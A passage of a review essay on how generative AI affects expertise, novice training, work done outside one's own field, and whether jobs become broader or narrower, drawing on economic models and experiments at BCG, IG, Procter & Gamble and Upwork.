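Beginners' jobs are also where practice-based knowledge comes from. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models what happens to the supply of experts when machines take over beginners' tasks. Everyone works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. An expert with skill *q* oversees *N* routine tasks, of which machines do *I* and novices do the rest. Her output is

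*q m*ᴵ *h*ᴺ⁻ᴵ

where *m* is the productivity of machines and *h* the lower productivity of novices. By working alongside her, each novice becomes exactly as skilled as she is. Since every working expert trains more than one novice, the methods of the best spread from one generation to the next, and the weakest experts can no longer afford to hire. In the long run, output is multiplied each period by (*N* − *I*)ᶿ, where *θ* is larger if exceptional skill is less rare.

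Ide illustrates the model with *N* = 2.7, *I* = 1 and *θ* = 0.5, values that are not meant as a forecast. Each working expert trains 1.7 novices, and output grows by about 30 percent a period. If machines take over another 0.5 of the tasks, each expert trains only 1.2 novices, and growth drops to about 10 percent. At first, output jumps by 68 percent, because machines are twice as productive as novices and the novices they replace can help experts who previously had no staff. Three periods later, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines.

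In this example, every novice still has a job, but those the best experts no longer need work for weaker experts and learn less. The next generation has as many experts as before, but fewer of them are excellent. The number of experts falls only if automation leaves fewer positions than novices, so that some novices have nobody to learn from. Counting entry-level jobs would therefore miss much of the loss of expertise.

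Firms may automate more than is good for the economy because the best experts don't receive the full value of their teaching. Novices pay for training by accepting lower wages, but wages can't fall below zero. A novice also can't borrow the difference, since a lender could neither verify what she had learned nor repossess it. A top expert choosing between a novice and a machine therefore ignores part of what the novice would gain from training. Ide cites McKinsey's 0.6 percent acceptance rate as a sign that places with the best mentors are underpriced, but notes that such firms also reject people because applicants differ in ability. In the model, automation lowers total welfare only if future incomes are given enough weight relative to present ones.

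Today's best experts gain from all this because they produce more with machines and lose nothing when novices go untrained. Their skills also stay valuable for longer, because the skill an expert needs to stay in business rises more slowly when fewer novices learn from the best. The premium for expertise can therefore grow while the number of excellent experts shrinks. So far, wage data support only part of this. The pay gap between seniors and juniors has widened, but mainly because juniors' pay fell, and the return to experience has dropped for workers with more than about eighteen years of it.

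Ide's result reverses if automation saves experts enough supervision time. A partner who needs two associates per case instead of three, but can now run twice as many cases, trains four people instead of three. Automating tasks from which novices learn nothing does no harm either, and new kinds of work for novices speed up the spread of skill. AI might also teach novices directly, and researchers have begun to test this in experiments. If AI could capture and apply tacit knowledge, as Ide thinks possible, the gap between experts might narrow and a good mentor might matter less.

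Nobody has yet tracked where juniors went when firms that adopted AI didn't hire them. Ide cites press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. There is better evidence that first jobs matter. Economists who finished their doctorates when few universities were hiring started out at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards. At one large company, younger software engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Where automation cuts novices off from good mentors, Ide suggests subsidising junior jobs that provide such mentoring, publicly supporting training modelled on medical residencies, and taxing or limiting some tools that automate beginners' work.

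## Using AI to work outside one's own field

A marketer whose web page breaks can now ask an AI model for help instead of waiting for a developer. If she fixes it, the developer's skill becomes slightly less scarce, even though AI has not taken over the developer's job. Most of the experiments described so far compared stronger and weaker workers doing the same work. Specialists may also face competition from capable people in other occupations, if AI lets them do the work without the training.

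### How often people try

*Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a report from OpenAI, measures how often people use ChatGPT for work outside their occupation. It uses a sample of more than 800,000 work-related messages from Americans in eight groups of occupations, including finance, design and law.

An AI model matched each message to the most similar activity in the O*NET database. Chin and Richmond call an activity generic if it resembles work done in most occupation groups, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings. An activity is within the user's occupation if O*NET links it, or one very similar in meaning, to that occupation. The remaining activities are task crossover, where a worker uses AI for a task that belongs to another occupation.

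Of all the messages, 61.5 percent were generic, 21.8 percent were within the user's occupation and 16.8 percent were crossover. OpenAI's other headline figure, 43.5 percent, is the crossover share excluding generic messages. That share ranges from 28 percent in the lowest group to 77 percent among people who work in customer experience.

Marketing tasks make up 8.9 percent of the messages from people in other occupations and engineering tasks make up 7.4 percent, the two largest shares. Design tasks make up 1.7 percent. The most common marketing request from people outside the field was for promotional material such as flyers and social media posts, and one of the most common engineering requests was for help with faulty software.

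Some of this crossover is probably not new, because O*NET describes how occupations divided work in the past and can miss what people actually do. For example, creating marketing materials is classed as a marketing task that other occupations borrow. It is most common in designers' messages, but graphic designers were making advertisements long before ChatGPT.

Crossover also probably makes up a smaller share of people's working hours than of their messages, because they have more reason to ask AI about things they can't already do. The researchers interviewed for *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026), who each worked in two fields, found AI most helpful in the field they knew less well. One learned little from it about operations management, her main subject, but said it was teaching her labour economics.

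Among people who send a typical number of messages, crossover is slightly more common in workspaces with two to five users (18.9 percent) than in those with more than a hundred (16.3 percent). Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small organisations may have no specialist to ask. If so, some of this work was not taken from specialists, because it would otherwise have gone undone. The heaviest users show no such trend.

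OpenAI's figures show that people often attempt other occupations' tasks, but not how well they do them. Chin and Richmond couldn't see whether anyone used ChatGPT's answer, how good it was, whether a specialist checked it or whether the user would have done the task anyway. They also didn't measure employment. OpenAI sells ChatGPT, so it benefits if employers believe the product lets staff do more kinds of work, but the report states these limits clearly.

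### Consultants attempting data science

*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports an experiment with general consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in the spring of 2024. A randomly chosen half got access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and a short training session in using it for technical problems. The other half got a session on the websites that programmers usually consult. Of the 573 who began, 487 completed the experiment. More than 60 percent had never coded or knew only the basics.

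Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

- **Coding:** write a program that cleans and combines two sets of sales data and finds the five best customers.
- **Statistics:** find the mistakes in an AI-generated plan for analysing data, and interpret graphs.
- **Prediction:** use past football results to work out how predictable each match was.

BCG's data scientists and OpenAI's researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT could help with them but would get them wrong by itself. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the same tasks without AI. An earlier draft, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, shows how far the consultants fell short of them, in percentage points:

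| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 20 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 17 |

In that draft, Wiles and colleagues wrote that consultants with AI coded as well as the data scientists, on the grounds that the remaining gap could have been due to chance. In the latest version, they reject that claim. Their new position is safer, since a comparison with only 44 data scientists can easily miss a real difference.

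The coding scores also make the consultants' work look more useful than it may have been. They measure how many of ten steps a consultant got right, but a program has to get all ten right to find the correct customers. Only 5 of the 167 consultants who submitted the coding task with AI got all ten right, and nobody without AI did.

AI helped beginners most at coding and statistics, but prior knowledge still helped. According to BCG, consultants who had never written code reached 84 percent of the data scientists' score on the coding task with AI, compared with 29 percent without it. Those who could already code came within about 5 points of the data scientists in both coding and statistics. BCG suggests that coding teaches people to break a problem into parts they can check, which would explain why coders also did better at statistics, although they may simply have known more statistics already.

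Even the beginners had some relevant experience. BCG notes that most consultants clean data in other software at work, so they knew roughly what a correct result looked like. Someone who had never handled data would probably have done worse.

After the tasks, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. The group that had used it did no better than the other, and BCG found that consultants who had done the coding task knew no more about coding than those who hadn't. They had spent only 90 minutes on each task and didn't know a test was coming, so people who use AI for months might learn more. But an ability that comes entirely from the tool is unlikely to earn a premium, because other people can get the tool too.

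The consultants who had used ChatGPT also became worse at judging what it could do. When shown four questions it couldn't answer, they rated its chances of success 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other group did. An outsider who trusts the tool too much may not realise when she needs a specialist.

The experiment's main limitation is that it compares outsiders who had AI with data scientists who didn't. An employer can usually give AI to both, and if AI also makes specialists better or faster, they may keep much of their lead.

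### Near and far outsiders

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos et al., 2025) avoided this problem by giving AI to some of the specialists too. It also compared outsiders from a related occupation with outsiders from an unrelated one.

The experiment took place at IG, a British financial trading company. According to Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, the participants were 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists. The web analysts regularly wrote articles for IG's website. The marketing specialists did related work but had not written such articles, and the technology specialists were mostly software developers and data scientists. Everyone outlined an article and then wrote it, some of them with IG's own AI tools. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the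 average grades, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | about 3.4 |

With AI, both groups of outsiders, the marketing specialists and the technology specialists, outlined articles about as well as the web analysts, but only the marketing specialists also wrote them about as well. Harvard Business Review reports that the technology specialists' articles scored 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it, while Rand gives 3.42 as their score with AI. By either figure, they scored about half a point lower than the marketing specialists.

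AI left people less to do on the outline than on the article. For the outline, it could supply the headings, keywords and main points. Outlines follow a template, so even a newcomer could tell whether the suggestions made sense. For the article, AI supplied a draft, but the writer had to decide which parts to keep.

Interviews with the participants suggest why the technology specialists made these decisions badly. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, a Fortune article (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), explains that the specialists judged the drafts as if they were technical documentation, which should be short and direct. They cut promotional phrases and calls to action, and made articles too short to do well in search results. One data scientist, who had never written such an article, admitted to having "added random stuff to make it more 'marketing'". Harvard Business Review reports that many others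 simply pasted in what the AI had written.

The marketing specialists had little practice at writing articles either, but they knew what a good one should achieve. AI supplied the writing skill they lacked, and they could judge the result. The technology specialists lacked both the skill and the judgement, and AI reliably made up only for the missing skill. Bojinov, one of the researchers, tells the workplace publication Charter that people who don't understand a field perform "at the baseline of the model". They may notice a blatant mistake, but they generally can't improve on the model's output.

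Suppose an AI-written marketing draft deserves a 3.5. A marketer who knows what to change might raise it to 3.9. A developer who pastes it in unchanged gets 3.5, and one who cuts the wrong passages gets less. The developer's skill with AI makes little difference here, because he doesn't know marketing. System administrators describe something similar in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026). One estimated that AI may complete 60 to 70 percent of a task, but said the remaining adjustments take expertise.

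This explanation is plausible and fits the consultants' results, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Only 12 web analysts took part, some with AI and some without, so each of their averages comes from a handful of people. The marketing specialists could have been noticeably worse than the web analysts without the researchers detecting it. The two groups of outsiders may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they wrote in their normal jobs. Charter adds that the results might differ for another kind of task, such as building a new product feature.

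If the pattern is general, the main threat to narrow specialists comes from people in neighbouring specialisms who use AI. Bojinov expects knowledge of a whole field such as marketing to remain vital, but doubts that people will still make a career of search engine optimisation, the work of getting pages to rank well in search results. Someone who specialises in a small part of a large field has many colleagues who know enough to judge AI's work in that specialism. A specialist whose subject has little in common with any other is better protected.

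Even people from distant fields may take some work from specialists when cost matters more than quality. Rand reports that AI cut the average time for writing an article from 87 minutes to 22. A company that needs only a passable article might therefore let a developer write one, much as Keynes's columnist might accept a worse website to avoid hiring an engineer.

### Technical and commercial staff at Procter & Gamble

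A much larger experiment tested whether AI could replace a colleague from another field. Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, ran it at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble in mid-2024. The published version covers 791 employees, who spent a day developing ideas for products, packaging or marketing in their own part of the business. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs, with one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. A random selection of individuals and pairs had an AI tool that ran on GPT-4.

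Expert judges rated the quality of each proposal without knowing how it had been produced. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people from different fields without it.

AI also helped people who seldom worked on new products. Working alone with AI, they scored 0.32 standard deviations above similar colleagues without it. Pairs without AI had a similar lead, 0.31, over individuals without AI when at least one member regularly developed products.

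Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, and the more technical proposals were neither better nor worse than the others. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this as a sign that AI helps people work outside their specialism.

Another explanation is that the same AI model wrote much of what both groups submitted. In many proposals, more than three quarters of the sentences came from the AI almost word for word. Two people who hand in a model's text will produce similar proposals whatever they know. The company may not mind, because the proposals were good, but it has less reason to pay for expertise if neither person has added much.

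The task also resembles the outlines at IG more than the articles, because participants had to propose a product but not make one. They were near outsiders too, since they had been at the company for 10 to 12 years on average and worked on problems from their own business unit. The experiment is good evidence that AI can supply another specialist's perspective early in a project, but it doesn't show that a marketer with AI can do a chemist's work.

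People were also worse at choosing between their ideas when they had AI. Each individual or pair came up with five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, while participants with AI did so about 37 percent of the time. The proposals made with AI were still better overall because the initial ideas were better.

Procter & Gamble donated money to Harvard Business School during this period, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. However, the researchers registered their plans in advance, and the judges didn't know who had used AI.

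### Freelancers who moved into programming

In these experiments, researchers decided who would attempt unfamiliar work, but in a market, people choose whether to try it and clients choose whether to hire them. In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied these choices on a large freelancing website from September 2021 to August 2023. They sorted 1.6 million jobs into 1,083 small markets by the skills clients asked for. They then used difference-in-differences to compare markets for skills close to what language models do with markets for other skills.

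After ChatGPT came out, the number of jobs in the more exposed markets fell by about 22 percent relative to the others. Bids from freelancers fell by only 17 percent, so competition for the remaining jobs increased, with about 14 percent more bids per job.

Competition increased most in programming. The number of bids fell less there than in other exposed markets, and differences in demand couldn't explain this. Liu and colleagues also ruled out an influx of new users as the cause. They then followed 132,260 freelancers who had bid for work both before and after ChatGPT's release, and found a shift towards jobs that required programming.

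ChatGPT probably encouraged this shift by making programming easier to learn and do, and by reducing demand for some of the other work freelancers had relied on. Freelancers whose previous work was more exposed to AI moved further towards programming, which suggests falling demand played a part. Programmers can therefore face more competition when AI takes over work in other fields, even if it doesn't affect their own.

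The freelancers who moved into programming were mostly the stronger ones, who had earned more per bid and had better ratings. In the BCG experiment, by contrast, AI raised coding scores most for beginners. But everyone in that experiment had to attempt the tasks, whereas freelancers had to decide that programming was worth the effort and then persuade a client to hire them. Able people may learn a new field faster, and clients may trust someone with good reviews even if the reviews are for other work.

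Liu and colleagues report that the freelancers who moved into programming also earned more as a result. This suggests that clients accepted at least some of their work, though stronger freelancers might have increased their earnings anyway. The study measured the shift by the jobs people bid for, which doesn't show how good their programs were. Bids per job also don't show how established programmers' pay changed, though more competition would normally lower it.

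Less experienced people may enter a field more readily when they don't need a client's approval first. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a research review, cites Cao and Bhatia's finding that AI encouraged people to start businesses, especially those without managerial experience or advanced business education. But AI may not help them run those businesses well. In the Kenyan experiment, AI advice helped only the owners who were already successful.

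### Whether the results hold for newer models

The three experiments took place in 2024 and the freelance data end in 2023, so the broad agreement between their results is not evidence that they still apply to the much more capable models of late 2026.

The size of the gaps is the result least likely to still hold. Wiles and colleagues used data-science tasks that GPT-4 couldn't complete by itself. If a newer model can complete them, a consultant who knows nothing about data science can match the data scientists by copying its answer. For short, self-contained exercises like these, the gap between outsiders and specialists is probably smaller now.

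The reason for the gap may still hold after its size changes. A developer using AI can write a marketing article as well as a web analyst only if the analyst can't improve the AI's draft. In that case, the developer can match her by leaving the draft alone, and her knowledge of marketing no longer gives her an advantage on this task. Otherwise, she keeps a lead even though both of them now produce better articles. Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit to move as AI improves, and advise companies to keep checking where it lies.

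Newer but less rigorous evidence suggests that knowledge of the field still helped in 2026. The system administrators whose views appeared in July said that AI made advanced tasks more accessible but that complex ones still required expertise, though they were describing their own impressions. Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions also suggests that knowledge of the field helped, but its users chose their own tasks. The Argentine experiment was more rigorous, but it compared people with more and less education, not specialists and outsiders.

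A good replication would have both specialists and outsiders use a current model to finish a piece of work, not just plan it. It would also grade the model's unedited output. If the specialists' work were no better than this output, their training would no longer be improving the result.

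## Whether AI makes jobs broader or narrower

A marketer who can fix her web page with AI may still save time by sending it to a developer, depending on how much faster the developer is and how long the problem takes to explain. Firms make the same comparison when they decide which tasks to combine into one job. Becker and Murphy's trade-off between the gains from specialising and the cost of coordinating specialists still applies, but AI can change both.

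Suppose a firm needs a sales analysis with charts. An analyst takes 40 minutes to do the analysis, and a designer takes 40 minutes to make the charts. Explaining the figures to the designer takes another 15 minutes of paid time. The analyst could make the charts herself in 60 minutes. Both earn the same hourly wage.

| | Two specialists | Analyst does both |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 + 40 + 15 = 95 | 40 + 60 = 100 |
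| AI cuts the analyst's time on charts to 45 minutes | 95 | 40 + 45 = 85 |
| AI cuts the hand-off to 5 minutes | 40 + 40 + 5 = 85 | 100 |
| AI does both | 85 | 85 |

Using one worker is cheaper than using two if the extra time she needs for her weaker task is shorter than the hand-off. Without AI, the analyst would need 20 extra minutes to make the charts and the hand-off takes only 15, so the firm uses two people. If AI helps her with the charts, the extra time falls to 5 minutes and the designer loses the work. But if AI writes the explanation instead, the designer's position is safer than before. Yang and An consider only the help with unfamiliar tasks when they argue for generalists.

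The analyst could also easily lose her advantage. If the same AI cuts the designer's time from 40 minutes to 30, the two specialists together take 85 minutes, the same as the analyst. She may also cost more per hour because she can do both tasks. Even when she takes 85 minutes and the specialists take 95, she is cheaper only if her hourly pay is less than about 12 percent above theirs. The example assumes that her charts are as good as the designer's, but the technology specialists' articles at IG suggest that this is often untrue.

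### When AI performs a chain of steps

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, make the extra cost of a versatile worker part of their model. Each task requires a certain amount of time and skill, and a worker's hourly wage is the sum of all the skills her job requires. What a job costs the firm is therefore

cost = (Σ *c*) × (Σ *t* + *h*)

where *c* is the skill each task requires, *t* is the time it takes and *h* is the time the worker spends handing her work on to the next person. The firm pays for every skill all the time, even though she uses only some of them at any moment. A university pays a professor's rate for the minutes she spends wiping the board. It puts up with this because finding and briefing a cleaner in the middle of a lecture would cost more.

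If hand-offs were free, the cheapest arrangement would give every task its own worker. With two tasks and a costly hand-off between them, the formula implies that one worker is cheaper if

*c*₁*h* > *c*₁*t*₂ + *c*₂*t*₁

The left side is the cost of the hand-off. The right side is the cost of paying a worker who does both tasks for the skill that lies idle while she uses the other.

In one example, a job has two tasks. The first requires a skill of 3 and takes one hour, the second requires a skill of 1 and takes two hours, and handing work from one worker to the other takes two and a half hours. Two workers cost 12.5 and one costs 12, so the firm gives both tasks to one worker. If AI does the first task, a person only has to check it, which requires a skill of 1. If checking takes an hour, two workers cost 5.5 and one costs 6, so the firm splits the job. If checking takes a quarter of an hour,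 two workers cost 4.75 and one costs 4.5, so the firm keeps the job with one worker.

The same AI system can make jobs narrower by reducing the skill a task requires and broader by reducing the time it takes. Shorter hand-offs favour narrow jobs, as in the charts example. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower. They argue that this would require measuring how much skill, time and coordination AI removes.

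The model probably overstates the cost of broad jobs, because it assumes that no two tasks draw on the same skill. Someone who knows statistics can use that knowledge both to analyse sales and to check a forecast. But the model also leaves out an advantage of narrow jobs, because it assumes that a worker who does ten tasks is as fast at each as someone who does only that task.

Being better than AI at a task doesn't guarantee that a specialist keeps it. When AI performs several steps in a row, a person has to check only the final output. Demirer and colleagues call such a sequence a chain. If one check takes *t* minutes and AI gets each step right with probability *q*, a chain of three steps takes on average

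*t* / (*q*₁*q*₂*q*₃)

minutes of human time, because the worker has to start again whenever AI fails. In one of their examples, a person needs 6 minutes for the middle step of three. AI gets that step right only 30 percent of the time, so on its own it would cost nearly 12 minutes of prompting and checking. If the firm considers each step separately, it leaves the middle step to the person, and all three steps take 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three and the worker checks only the end, they take 15.6. The specialist in the middle step loses her work because stopping for her costs too much.

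Demirer and colleagues found signs of chaining in data on how people use Anthropic's AI model Claude. They matched this use to 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had recorded in order. They also matched it to the task lists of American occupations, which they used AI to put in order. The steps that people gave to AI tended to be next to each other. People were also more likely to give AI a particular step in processes where they gave it the neighbouring steps too. This supports the part of the economic model in which job boundaries stay fixed. Demirer and colleagues think it is too early to test how firms will redraw those boundaries.

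### Weak and strong bundles

Some tasks are hard to separate even when AI can do one of them well. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) models a job with two tasks, where AI can either help the worker with one task or do it alone. If the firm can separate the tasks cheaply, the bundle is weak, and AI takes over one task and leaves the worker a narrower job. If separating them is costly, the bundle is strong, and the worker keeps both tasks while AI makes her better at the whole job.

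When AI narrows a job, the number of workers may not fall at first. If AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that firms still need as many people for the remaining task. Workers start to lose once demand is so inelastic that customers buy little more when the price falls.

In *The task is not the job*, published in Silicon Continent, Garicano gives three reasons why the tasks in a job may form a strong bundle, meaning one that is hard to split up. First, a firm may not know in advance which tasks a customer will need. At a Chinese customer-service company that had used its own AI model for two years, a manager said that switching between AI and people within a conversation would cost too much. Second, doing one task may help with another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better because she has spoken to the patient. Third, when AI drafts a document that a person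 signs, it can be hard to tell who caused a mistake, so clients want one person to be responsible for the whole document.

Travel agents' work was a weak bundle of tasks, since customers could book flights online without giving up anything else an agent did for them. Employment at American travel agencies is now more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000. The agents who remained moved to planning expensive trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025, though part of this rise may reflect which agents left rather than raises for those who stayed.

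Garicano calls accountants' work a strong bundle and bookkeeping clerks' work a weak one. An accountant interprets tax law for a particular client and is legally liable for the audit she signs. In official projections, the number of American accountants and auditors grows by 5 percent over a decade, while the number of clerks falls by 6 percent. The contrast fits the theory, but Garicano chose the labels knowing how the occupations had fared. A proper test would classify occupations before AI affected them and then see what happened to them.

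The strength of a bundle also doesn't determine what the remaining work pays. Online booking left travel agents with the work that required more knowledge. If AI takes the expert part instead, workers end up in a position like that of Autor and Thompson's taxi drivers. According to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a summary of his July talk, Garicano fears that cheaper coordination will let AI take over one task after another until only "shells" of jobs remain. Many people could do these jobs, so pay would fall.

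This seems to contradict the argument that Keynes reports, in which Garicano expects AI to reverse the trend towards specialisation. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* describes Garicano's example of a historian who studies only 13 May 1775. She would have to consult the specialists on 12 and 14 May so often that her extra depth wouldn't be worth it. If coordination takes almost no effort, such extreme specialisation starts to make sense. Keynes's columnist, by contrast, avoids coordinating with the web engineer altogether. Both arguments can be right, about different jobs or about the same job at different times.

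### Regrouping tasks without automating them

AI can change who does which tasks even if it does none of them itself. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) ranks tasks by the expertise they require, as Autor and Thompson do, but lets the boundaries between jobs move. In the paper, a job pays the rate for its hardest task, so adding easier tasks to it wastes expensive time, but giving them to someone else means that person has to work out what has already happened.

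A solicitor who handles a house sale might also fill in the registration forms, because an assistant would need an hour to understand the file. If AI can summarise the file in five minutes, the assistant can take over the forms. This makes the solicitor's job narrower and the assistant's broader, even though AI doesn't fill in the forms itself. The solicitor's wage needn't change, because she still does the hardest task.

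In Gans's model, the effect of automating a task with AI depends on how people use the machine. A machine with a standardised interface, which lets anyone supply the input and use the output, splits the job. If operating the machine requires the worker's own knowledge of the case, it can broaden a job in the middle of the range of expertise, as long as the number of jobs stays the same. The most expert job may also survive while the less expert one below it disappears. For example, a solicitor with AI might take back drafting that she used to give to a junior.

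Such changes are a problem for studies that compare occupations by AI exposure. Firms may split jobs in some exposed occupations and combine them in others, and both can affect pay. Gans warns in an earlier abstract of the same paper that ignoring these changes could bias the results in either direction. Researchers would have to observe how job boundaries moved to correct for the bias.

Gans's model differs most from Demirer and colleagues' in what a broad job costs. Suppose a firm wants one person to do both tax law and software design, and the two are equally difficult. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the firm has to pay for both skills. In Gans's, the wage depends only on the hardest task, so adding an equally hard one doesn't raise it. Gans's assumption makes sense for a solicitor and her assistant, since the solicitor can do everything the assistant can. For narrow experts in different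 fields, it has the same weakness as Autor and Thompson's single scale of expertise. Demirer and colleagues' assumption is more realistic for these experts, even if it exaggerates how little their skills overlap.

Garicano and colleagues give more weight to whether a job's tasks can be separated. This probably matters most in work such as medicine, where mistakes are serious and one task informs the next. Garicano told Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that radiologists spend only about 30 percent of their time looking at scans. A hospital with excellent software for reading scans could still need someone who had seen the scans to advise the surgeon.

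### What clients ask freelancers to do

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a November report by OpenAI and Upwork, provides the most direct evidence on how clients combine tasks. It compares AI-related postings on Upwork with other postings. A posting counts as AI-related if the client asks for AI skills, requires AI tools or wants someone to improve AI output.

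| | AI-related postings | Other postings |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of distinct tasks | 3.35 | 3.19 |
| Share of task pairs that used to be uncommon | 8.4% | 2.4% |

AI-related postings are more likely to contain three or four tasks and less likely to contain one or two, but no more likely to contain five or more. A pair of tasks is uncommon if the two appeared together in fewer than 200 postings before the generative AI era. Some clients, for example, want AI-generated video together with editing and motion graphics.

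Clients also offer more money for AI-related projects, with fixed budgets about 52 percent higher than for other postings in the same category of work and the same month. Hourly rates are only about 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers on hourly contracts work about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, so the larger budgets probably pay mostly for larger projects. They are weak evidence that clients pay a premium for people who can combine skills, because such a premium should also raise hourly rates.

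Chin and colleagues rightly call these comparisons descriptive, since they don't follow the same kind of project before and after clients began to use AI. A client who wants a chatbot built and connected to an app might want a large project for reasons unrelated to AI's effect on job boundaries. Comparing postings within a category removes only some of the differences between projects, since web development, for example, includes both small repairs and entire websites. Clients who write longer descriptions may also appear to want more tasks.

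The uncommon pairs have a similar problem, because a task with only 300 earlier postings would have had to appear with the same other task in two thirds of them for the pair to count as established. Most of the tasks themselves were not new. In 98.6 percent of cases, both had appeared in at least 200 earlier postings. The largest group of uncommon pairs joins an AI task to a traditional one. When both tasks were traditional, only 2 to 3 percent of the pairs in AI-related postings were uncommon, about the same as in other postings. Clients are adding AI work to existing kinds of projects, but there is little sign that they are combining older specialisms in new ways.

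A posting also describes a single project rather than a freelancer's whole job. A freelancer who wins a project with four tasks may pass some of them on to others, and one who does a single task for each client may do a different task every day. Both companies benefit if the report encourages clients to use AI and hire freelancers for ambitious projects, though its methods section clearly describes the data's limits.

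Some clients may be broadening their own jobs instead, for example by writing their own blog posts. Content writing makes up 14.5 percent of the ChatGPT conversations in the report but only 1.3 percent of Upwork postings. Between early 2023 and early 2025, Upwork postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Of 63 categories of work, 43 fit the same pattern, in which work that was relatively common in ChatGPT conversations lost share on Upwork and work that was relatively uncommon gained it. The other 20 categories did the opposite.

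### What employers ask for

Ordinary job advertisements contain weaker hints that jobs are becoming broader. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which draws on 750 million Chinese job advertisements, finds that employers mentioned technical work alongside coordination, documentation and compliance more often in early 2026 than in late 2023. This could mean that engineers now do more of their own administration. But phrases about coordinating and reporting are among the most formulaic in job advertisements. The paper warns that employers may just be adding more of them, and does not treat the pattern as evidence that firms have redesigned jobs.

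Danish workers report that employers have added tasks such as overseeing AI and integrating it into other work, according to a 2026 version of Humlum and Vestergaard's research quoted in Noahpinion's *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*. These tasks may have made the workers' jobs broader, or they may have replaced other tasks.

When some workers' jobs become broader, other people's may become more specialised. Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, argue that AI makes general mental work easy for its users by moving the complexity elsewhere in the organisation. Financial advisers at the bank Morgan Stanley, for instance, have a tool that summarises a client meeting, drafts the follow-up email and updates the records within seconds, so they can do all this without an assistant. But other people manage the data, test the model and make sure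 that it complies with financial regulations.

Hasan and colleagues expect such specialists to become more valuable. Their argument is conceptual and relies on a few companies' reports about themselves, so it doesn't show how many of these jobs there are. One team can maintain a tool for thousands of advisers, so even if the new specialists are well paid, they may be far fewer than the assistants whose work the tool replaces.

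### Whether broader jobs would be new

If AI makes jobs broader, the change would not be new. Jackson (2025), in *The Division of Rationalized Labor*, argues that workers in many occupations have taken on a wider range of tasks in recent decades, contrary to what classical economists expected. In Adam Smith's pin factory, one man drew the wire and another cut it. Today machines do both, and the O*NET database lists sixteen main tasks for the people who operate wire-drawing machines, including testing products, keeping inventory and making small repairs. Construction workers also spend more time on safety and reporting than they did fifty years ago.

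Occupations have also become less distinct from one another. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) tracks occupations over four decades and finds that more and more tasks are shared by several of them. This trend began long before generative AI, so if it continues over the next few years, that would not by itself be evidence that AI is the cause.

Neither finding means that depth has become less important. An operator with sixteen tasks still mainly knows how to draw wire, and a surgeon who now enters her own records has a broader job but is no less specialised in surgery. Skoglund and colleagues' finding that most new work came from specialisation also suggests that depth still matters. Economies can create ever narrower occupations while the people in those occupations take on more reporting, checking and administration.

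It would be unusual for whole specialisms to merge, so that one person did work that used to require a lawyer, an accountant and a programmer. None of the evidence from Upwork or job advertisements shows this happening on a large scale. The nearest precedent may be the Japanese companies, described by Noahpinion, that until recently moved office workers between departments such as personnel, accounting and product design. That system has been in decline for years, and the lack of specialisation may have contributed to the low productivity of Japanese offices.

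Noahpinion expects AI to make such generalists useful again. AI's weaknesses change so quickly that companies can't easily hire a specialist for each one, so they may prefer people who can move from one to the next. This is speculation, but a system that worked poorly before might work better, though only if AI can supply the knowledge that the salarymen lacked when they arrived in a new department and newcomers can notice its mistakes.

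## Expertise as a means of directing and checking AI

A company that uses AI to prepare its tax returns still needs someone to direct the AI, notice its mistakes and answer for what the company files. The main reply to the erosion argument is that these tasks require knowledge of tax. Jarrahi (2026), in *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?*, argues that AI has made analysis easier to produce but no easier for experts to understand or verify. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), today's gains from AI come largely from people who learned their fields without it and so know what to ask and where a confident answer is likely to be wrong.

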